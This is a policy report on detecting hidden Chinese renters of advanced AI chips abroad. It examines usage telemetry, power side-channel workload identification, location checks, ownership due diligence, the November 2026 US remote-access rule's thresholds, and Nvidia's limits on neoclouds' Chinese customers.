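The first sign would help in the earlier example of a Singapore company with three employees, whose parent had 60 engineers in Shenzhen. If each engineer had a separate login, the provider would almost certainly notice them. But a tenant that rents whole servers often manages its own users, so the provider may see only a few administrators.

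The time of day when an account is active is limited evidence of where its user is. Singapore, Malaysia and all of mainland China share a time zone, so engineers in Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur start work at about the same hour. Training jobs also run unattended, day and night.

Data transfers are a better sign, but they are easy to miss. Even over a 1-gigabit connection, a customer could download the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in under 20 minutes. Training data can be far larger, but it does not have to be sent over a network. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with their data on hard drives in their suitcases.

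### Telling training from other work

A customer's activity can also contradict what it told the provider. Suppose a Singapore company says it needs 2,000 GPUs to run a shopping assistant, but the machines spend three months training a model. The provider would have good reason to ask whose model it is.

Researchers have become quite good at identifying a chip's workload from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded its electricity use ten million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The parameter update in each training step made training especially recognisable.

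*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses physical readings, such as power, that Nvidia's standard monitoring software already collects, so it does not slow the machine down. WAVE, a rival method that distinguishes types of inference, was right 87 to 93 per cent of the time but had an overhead of at least 1,200 per cent, which no paying customer would tolerate.

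The cheaper method is also easier to fool because, as Gargiulo points out, someone can fake or replay the software's readings. A tenant that has installed its own operating system on a rented server might be able to do this, but the provider still controls the power supply and could put a probe on it. Gargiulo's result comes from a single chip, so it is unclear whether a probe would work as well in a data centre with thousands of GPUs sharing one job.

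None of these methods identifies the user. If a Shanghai start-up and a Malaysian bank trained the same model on the same machines, their power readings would look much the same. The provider can learn whether a customer described its work truthfully, but a customer that is open about training a model would pass that check.

Usage is harder to interpret when a developer trains one model on several providers' machines at once, a case that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers. A provider might notice regular bursts of data going to a competitor's data centre. But the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the bursts rarer or less regular. Without information from the others, each provider would see only a medium-sized customer.

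### Why a chip's location does not identify its user

Much recent work on enforcement is about proving where a chip is. One method measures how quickly the chip replies to a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away. A cryptographic key in the chip confirms that the reply came from the right chip.

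Location checks on exported AI chips would be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require these checks.

Location checks could do a lot against smuggling. In a US criminal case, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. Those dummies could not have answered the message sent in a location check.

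But INF Tech's racks would pass every such test, because the racks have stayed in Jakarta and only their users are in Shanghai.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could prove more than their location. A customer might show that a job met certain conditions, such as a size limit, without revealing its code or data. This could settle a dispute about what the customer was doing. Identifying who ordered the work would still require contracts and company records, because the computation itself doesn't contain that information.

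### Privacy, cost and small providers

The most important checks for the chip rule need not be the most intrusive. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes every beneficial owner's home address, date of birth and identity number. Investigators might need these details to find a person, but a provider could leave most of them out if it only wants to know whether its customer's parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen. For that, it needs an ownership chart and evidence of where each company's managers work.

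Usage monitoring can expose more valuable secrets. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites earlier research in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network the GPU was running. AI developers would not want a provider, especially one that also develops AI, to collect such data on their unreleased models. Chip-hours and the number of connected GPUs are much less sensitive, and providers already need them for billing.

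Identity checks can become expensive when they cover everyone, as they do in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect their own scheme to cost far less because few customers use as much computing as it takes to train a leading model. Those customers also already negotiate with sales staff, who check that they can pay.

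The argument is convincing for large clusters but less so for small accounts. Someone can start renting on Vast.ai with $5 of credit, so even a $2 identity check would cost 40 per cent of the first payment. A high threshold would spare small marketplaces and their customers. It would also let through the single servers that Chinese universities sought in the tenders Reuters found, but that seems acceptable if the aim is to stop the training of leading models.

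Egan and Heim thought in 2023 that the burden would fall mainly on rich companies such as Microsoft and Google. Since then, much smaller companies such as Aolani have sought some of the largest Chinese tenants. A neocloud of that size may not have a compliance department, but it can afford a law firm for one very large contract.

Even well-designed rules may achieve little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored a reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. The government would also need people to read what providers sent in. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and would rather have private auditors do much of the checking. BIS would first have to set up a system to accredit them.

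### How outsiders have traced users

Journalists and researchers cannot demand a customer's ownership chart, so they look for records that companies have had to file. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) combined Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers. C4ADS also traced RiCloud AI's ownership for CBS News.

The Chinese records were procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The analysts searched them for restricted chips, then looked up the buyers and suppliers in company databases. They found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a state research institute that ordered four A100s as part of a communications platform. The supplier belonged to a state-linked technology group and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

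The trade data show 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third part of the study found that Megaspeed had a network of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China.

C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it could count only chips that the documents named. Even so, the amounts are tiny compared with the rental deals. INF Tech alone had access to about 40 times as many GPUs as the universities had bought.

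More importantly, the contracts and shipments concern chips that were physically in China or on their way there. A larger study by Costello (2026) also covers such chips. It was produced for WireScreen, which sells ownership data and so benefits from showing how useful that data is. The study uses more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records to map a network of 374 organisations, including shell companies, that bought or supplied Nvidia chips.

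The same methods work less well for remote use, because an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia leaves no customs record, as a shipment would. Outsiders have found renters mainly when something else about the deal left a trace. The main examples are the Chinese tenders, the pledge to Apex in Malaysia and Megaspeed's internal contract approvals. A private company that pays its rent on time and asks for no security might leave no trace.

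The US government has also tried to map this trade. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in August that the BIS enforcement office began its review in the summer of 2026, a few days after the White House accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. The office's list of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely was unusual for an enforcement office, since remote use was generally legal. It was also unclear whether BIS had the power to police cloud contracts, because Congress had written its powers with physical goods in mind. BIS could use such a list to decide where to send agents and which governments to ask for help, but it would still have to get the tenants' names from the data centres.

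## How the November 2026 US rule and Nvidia's limits treat layered customers

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has legally required companies that sell, own or operate advanced chips to check whether Chinese companies will use them remotely. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The part on remote access is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. Nvidia and the companies that sell its chips have also set their own limits on Chinese customers, and these work quite differently from the government's.

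BIS had been considering the problem since 2023, but a scandal seems to have affected the timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the affair involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence.)

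### How a rule about chips reaches a rental

Under section 744.24, anyone who exports an advanced chip, moves it between two foreign countries, or changes its use or user within one foreign country (an "in-country transfer") needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chip will be in a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company a significant amount of computing power. The Chinese company doesn't have to own or receive anything. The section does not make renting out a computer an export. The law firm Wiley argues in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

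Chips that are already abroad can also need a licence. If a Malaysian data centre buys 2,000 GPUs to serve local banks and rents them to a Shanghai developer a year later, the change of use counts as a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. The owner could be a finance company that has leased the servers to a neocloud and has never dealt with the tenant.

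Morrison Foerster adds that it makes no difference whether the company holding the chips took part in the original sale, so a neocloud that buys used servers is treated the same as one that buys new ones. Building US chips into a foreign product does not avoid the rule either, because the exemption that US export rules often give foreign-made goods with only a small share of US parts is not available here.

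BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It is too early to know how many applications BIS will approve.

### Whose use counts

The rule covers computing power that a data centre provides, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. "Indirectly" covers a Chinese company that rents through a reseller. "For" covers work that someone else orders on a Chinese company's behalf, and the ultimate-parent test covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary that rents for itself.

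The duty to investigate customers seems narrower than this. Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. Ownership checks do not reveal a reseller's clients, so a data centre that wants to be sure it isn't giving indirect access has to ask about the clients too.

### What "knowledge" means

As in the older export rules, a company has "knowledge" if it is aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer this awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning more.

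For example, a neocloud's sales manager who learns that a client's engineers all work in Hangzhou and leaves this out of the file shows conscious disregard. Telling a reseller not to mention whom the servers are for is wilful avoidance. A neocloud probably does not have knowledge if it asks, gets a plausible answer with supporting documents and has no reason to doubt it, even if the answer turns out to be a lie.

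The regulations don't define "high probability" as a percentage. In the earlier invented example, failing a simple check raised the chance that a customer had a hidden Chinese end user from 2 per cent to 3.3 per cent. That is not a high probability, though it may be a reason to ask more questions. By contrast, a new company with no engineers that pays a $2 billion deposit almost certainly has a large backer, but that backer could be a Gulf investment fund. If the provider then sees that the company's office is in a building leased by Alibaba, the provider would find it hard to deny knowledge.

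Each company's liability depends on what it knows at the time of its own transaction. If a neocloud gives false answers to a server maker's sensible questions, the neocloud has done something wrong, but the server maker may not have. The companies closest to the end user therefore face the greatest legal risk, which is reasonable because they can find out the most. The risk is also larger than most providers faced before, since a civil penalty under US export law can reach twice the value of the transaction.

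### How many chips exceed the threshold

A "significant" amount of computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP. The table shows how many chips this takes, using Nvidia's specifications without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP per GPU | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | About 2,400, or 301 servers with eight each |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760, or 95 servers with eight each |
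| GB200 | 40,000 | Just over 300, or five racks with 72 each |
| GB300 | 60,000 | Just over 200, or three racks with 72 each |

Four GB200 racks contain 288 GPUs and total about 11.5 million TPP, just below the threshold. GB300 racks are no faster on 16-bit numbers but about 50 per cent faster on 4-bit ones. Because TPP is based on the highest result across number formats, three GB300 racks total almost 13 million.

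A cluster just below the threshold can still train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Its H800 chips had the same TPP as H100s, so 750 H100s could do the same computing in about five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, a cluster 2.7 times the threshold. Developers of the leading 2026 models need much more computing power than that.

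Almost all the purchases in the tenders Reuters found fall below the threshold. One server with eight A100s, such as SUSTech's, reaches about 0.3 per cent of the threshold. Only the 500 servers that USTC's Suzhou institute sought would exceed it, and those servers may have been inside China.

TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing done. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week therefore exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, although the second gets over 130 times as much computing.

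### One customer or all of them together

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, each has about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have nearly 16 million.

BIS's summary of the rule first describes the control as covering computing power for "an entity", but uses the plural "companies" when explaining what happens if a data centre changes its use. The law firm Wiley also describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "an entity", while another firm, Morrison Foerster, writes "companies".

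Morrison Foerster's account gives slightly more support to adding the customers together. The firm describes the threshold as a total for a data centre and advises operators to consider keeping the computing that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest. This advice is precautionary and doesn't prove what BIS meant. The firm also lists how the total is calculated among the main issues for public comment, so BIS may clarify it. Until then, a cautious provider would count all its Chinese customers together.

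According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that serves Chinese customers with 8 million TPP in Malaysia and another 8 million in Indonesia exceeds the threshold if it runs the two sites as one system. If it runs them separately, each site seems to be below the threshold, even if the same tenant rents both.

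### Data centres inside the United States

Data centres in the United States seem to fall outside section 744.24. The section requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and US regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A US cloud company that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Virginia does none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says the controls aim to prevent misuse of computing power in foreign data centres, although its reference to data centres "wherever located" could suggest that those in the United States are covered.

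A Shanghai company could therefore apparently rent 10,000 GPUs in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under the section, while renting 1,000 in Malaysia would require one. But US authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia and demand its records much more easily than one in Malaysia. The older restrictions on support for weapons and military intelligence work also still apply in Virginia.

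### How the rule applies to four layered customers

The Singapore reseller described earlier rented 200 servers in Malaysia for a company in Shanghai. If each server had eight H100s, the client would have about 25 million TPP, twice the threshold. The rule clearly covers the client's indirect access. The seller needs a licence if both it and the Malaysian neocloud buying the servers know who the client is. A seller that asks is entitled to a truthful answer, and the neocloud can no longer say that renting to a Chinese company makes no difference.

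A change of client is harder to deal with. If the reseller originally served a Malaysian bank and switches to the Shanghai company after six months, only the reseller may know, and it merely rents time on the neocloud's chips. BIS could argue that the reseller is the "other party making the transfer", but it is probably a legal question whether a company can transfer a chip it has never possessed.

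The rule works better for shell companies with a Chinese parent, because the ultimate-parent test applies however many holding companies stand in between. It is weaker when a shell's listed owner is an independent investor but the shell rents computing for a Chinese company under a private agreement. An ownership check would not reveal the Chinese company, although the computing would still be "for" it.

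An anchor tenant is the easiest case. When a neocloud orders servers because a Chinese developer has promised to rent all of them, the neocloud knows what they are for before it buys them. Before November 2026, it could argue that it was buying them for its own cloud business. That argument no longer helps with new orders because the licence now depends on who will use the computing power, even if the neocloud owns and operates the servers. An intermediary could still sign as the tenant, but lenders and server makers would want to know who was behind such a large commitment.

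The rule is weakest against a user spread across many small providers. If a Shenzhen group rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, each provider would supply about 11 million TPP. The group would have 55 million, more than four times the threshold, without any provider exceeding it. If the group connected the five sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they were linked data centres, but each provider could realise that it needed a licence only if it knew about the others. This route is possible but less attractive than a single cluster, because the group would lose some speed and have to manage five contracts.

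### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. Bureau of Industry and Security officials reasoned that these don't pose the same threat to national security.

This exception could be large because some of the biggest Chinese renters run such systems. ByteDance selects videos for TikTok's users, and Alibaba's Lazada recommends products to shoppers in South-East Asia. Either could need thousands of GPUs for reasons unrelated to building a rival to the leading US models.

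But the same GPUs can run a recommender system in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and a provider that rents out whole servers cannot see which the tenant is doing. Measuring power use might reveal that a training job is running, but recommender systems need training too, so this wouldn't show which kind of model it is. The provider may have to rely on the tenant's description, perhaps backed by a contract that lets an auditor check the software.

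A recommender system also has to run where its data is, and it needs steady capacity to serve its users. If a Chinese online retailer with few customers outside China rented a cluster in Malaysia, ran it at full speed for three months and then stopped, the provider would have good reason to doubt that the retailer was using it to recommend products.

### Services that were already running

Data centres that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. BIS warns that data centres without a licence by that date could "face future export restrictions".

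The threat is vague, but it gives BIS influence over companies outside the United States. A neocloud in Malaysia needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, so losing access to them could hurt it more than losing one tenant. The threat matters much less to a company set up to serve a single Chinese developer, which could run its machines until they wear out and might never need to buy more. But if that company ignored the rule, BIS could also put it on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, which would make even spare parts hard to get.

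BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the headquarters test, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about deployments before the rule open to challenge. A data centre whose older deployment was lawful is only asking to continue it when it applies for a licence. But if BIS thinks the deployment was unlawful, an application that describes the tenant, the machines and the start date could give investigators evidence against the applicant. A provider with a doubtful older deal might therefore hesitate to apply.

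### Licences that do not depend on knowledge

The rule's licence requirement for five countries may catch more hidden tenants than section 744.24 does. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. They need one even if they have no reason to think that a Chinese company is involved.

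The licence requirement applies even if the paperwork doesn't name a hidden tenant. Before the chips ship, BIS can ask the buyer who will use them, then refuse the licence if the answer is unconvincing or approve it on condition that no Chinese company gets access. Nearly all the large deals described earlier, including Megaspeed's, Indosat's and Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia, are for sites in the first four countries.

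The main exemption covers companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, provided the exporter reports the shipments. A US neocloud could therefore still receive chips in Malaysia without a licence for that destination. If it rented them to a reseller with Chinese clients, detection would again depend on what the neocloud knew, or had deliberately avoided learning, about those clients.

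Providers can also set up outside the five countries. Australia, where Derek Aw installed his servers, is not among them, and neither is the Philippines, where Aolani has announced a project. BIS can add countries, and it has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. These threats may encourage those governments to investigate their own data centres, whose operators know far more about their tenants than BIS does.

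Nvidia seems to have initially restricted supply more than the rule required. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Asian countries while it worked out how to comply.

### Nvidia's 51 per cent condition

Nvidia started to limit its customers' Chinese business before BIS acted. On 3 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Five people familiar with the matter described the condition (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). It applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

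The condition covered all of Nvidia's customers, not only those in Asia, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same report.

An instruction passed on verbally leaves customers without an agreed text, even when the reason is innocent, such as a need to act quickly. Accounts already differ on what the 51 per cent measures. Stan writes of "services", while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a revenue threshold. A later version of the limit refers to the share of a customer's GPUs.

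These measures can give very different results. For example, a neocloud might rent 600 old H100s to Chinese customers at $2 an hour and 400 new B300s to everyone else at $7.19. The Chinese customers would use 60 per cent of the GPUs but provide only 29 per cent of the revenue, so the neocloud would comfortably meet a condition based on revenue but fail one based on GPUs.

Measuring by share of revenue would also favour large companies with other businesses. If all of Indosat's sales counted, it could rent every one of its GPUs to a Chinese developer and still earn most of its money from Indonesian telephone customers. Aolani would not have this advantage, because nearly all its hardware would be for ByteDance.

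### Sellers that allow no Chinese tenants

By late November, some companies selling Nvidia chips had reportedly gone further and would not supply neoclouds if any of the resulting capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter.

The three limits apply differently to the same provider. The table assumes that the government's threshold counts all Chinese customers at one data centre and Nvidia's limit counts GPUs.

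| Neocloud | US rule | Nvidia's condition | Sellers' condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s, all rented to Chinese customers | No licence under section 744.24 | Fails | Fails |
| 10,000 H100s, 4,000 of them rented to Chinese customers | Licence required | Passes | Fails |
| 10,000 H100s, 100 of them rented to Chinese customers | No licence under section 744.24 | Passes | Fails |

Nvidia's condition mainly prevents deals in which a provider exists to serve a Chinese tenant. It does little to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get from large providers. In the second case, they have 63 million TPP, more than five times the government's threshold.

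The sellers' condition is stricter than the law, but it makes legal sense. A seller that accepts no Chinese tenants can ask the neocloud for a single signed statement instead of tracking how much each Chinese tenant uses and which sites are linked. If the neocloud later breaks its promise, the seller can argue that it did not know.

But the condition seems to apply only to the chips being sold. A neocloud could keep its promise by putting its American and Malaysian customers on the new machines and moving its Chinese tenants to the old ones. The new chips would still free up capacity for Chinese customers.

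### Measuring a share when clients are unnamed

Nvidia and the sellers need to know who a neocloud's customers are. If 30 per cent of its capacity goes to openly Chinese customers, 30 per cent to named customers from elsewhere and 40 per cent to resellers that don't name their clients, the Chinese share could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. If the neocloud counts each reseller by its place of registration, it will report 30 per cent and pass. To be sure it actually meets Nvidia's limit, it would have to show that Chinese companies use less than about 48 per cent of the resellers' capacity.

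The government's threshold can be easier to check because it is a fixed amount. If the neocloud has 1,000 H100s, even 70 per cent of them provide only about 11 million TPP, so the neocloud is below the threshold whoever the resellers' clients are. If it has 2,000, its Chinese customers could be using between about 9.5 million and 22 million TPP, so it would have to find out who those clients are. The sellers' condition is the hardest to verify because a single hidden client would breach it.

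Nvidia now appears to require neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips to them, according to The Information, as relayed by Faisal. Nvidia declined to comment. Demand for its chips still exceeds supply, so it may want the lists partly to see which neoclouds have real customers.

A customer list would identify an anchor tenant that signs in its own name. But it would show a reseller only as a reseller and Apex only as a Singapore company, so Nvidia would still have to ask about clients and parent companies. The lists could be more useful in combination, because Nvidia could notice the same unfamiliar Singapore company on five neoclouds' lists, a pattern that none of the neoclouds could see. Nvidia would then also have more "knowledge" in the legal sense, which would make it harder to claim later that it had no reason for suspicion.

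### How the market and China reacted

Before the rule came out, Chinese AI companies were seeking to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to three people cited in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). Some had contacted data centres, and a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Smaller developers were considering approaching providers in South-East Asia.

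The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already providing computing power when BIS published the rule, so a late reservation, such as a contract signed on 12 November for machines that would start in January, might not qualify.

Chips were already expensive on the black market, where a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million in early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If renting abroad becomes harder, more Chinese buyers may turn to smuggled chips, which the new rule does nothing to trace.

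In the legal market, the rule seems to have left some owners with too many chips. Some put their B300s up for resale, and Stan reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month, to $7.19 an hour. Such a small fall after a sudden change suggests that other customers wanted much of the capacity. It could also mean that many Chinese tenants had not yet left, since their providers had until February to get licences.

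Investors expected a larger effect. Faisal reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave fell about 27 and 20 per cent respectively in the second half of November. The rule was probably not the only reason, because Jensen Huang resigned and returned as Nvidia's chief executive in the same month.

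China objected to the restrictions and threatened countermeasures over the US rule. Asked earlier about Nvidia's 51 per cent condition, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report but hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country. Stan notes that about a year earlier, China itself banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to support domestic suppliers. Private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba still rented Nvidia chips abroad, and they now stand to lose the most from the US rule.
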